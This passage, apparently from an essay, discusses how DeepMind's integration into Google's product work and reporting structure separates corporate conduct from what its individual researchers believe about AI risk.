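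But these were presumably decisions for Google, and Google's conduct is poor evidence of what any particular person at DeepMind believes. For years DeepMind worked without pressure to contribute to Google's profits. By January 2026, as Albergotti observes, it was central to transforming Google's main products, and since August its head has reported directly to Sundar Pichai. A researcher there may worry about extinction while the company's lawyers draft a statement about a security test, without either being insincere. The founders foresaw something like this in 2014, when they asked for a board that didn't answer to Google.
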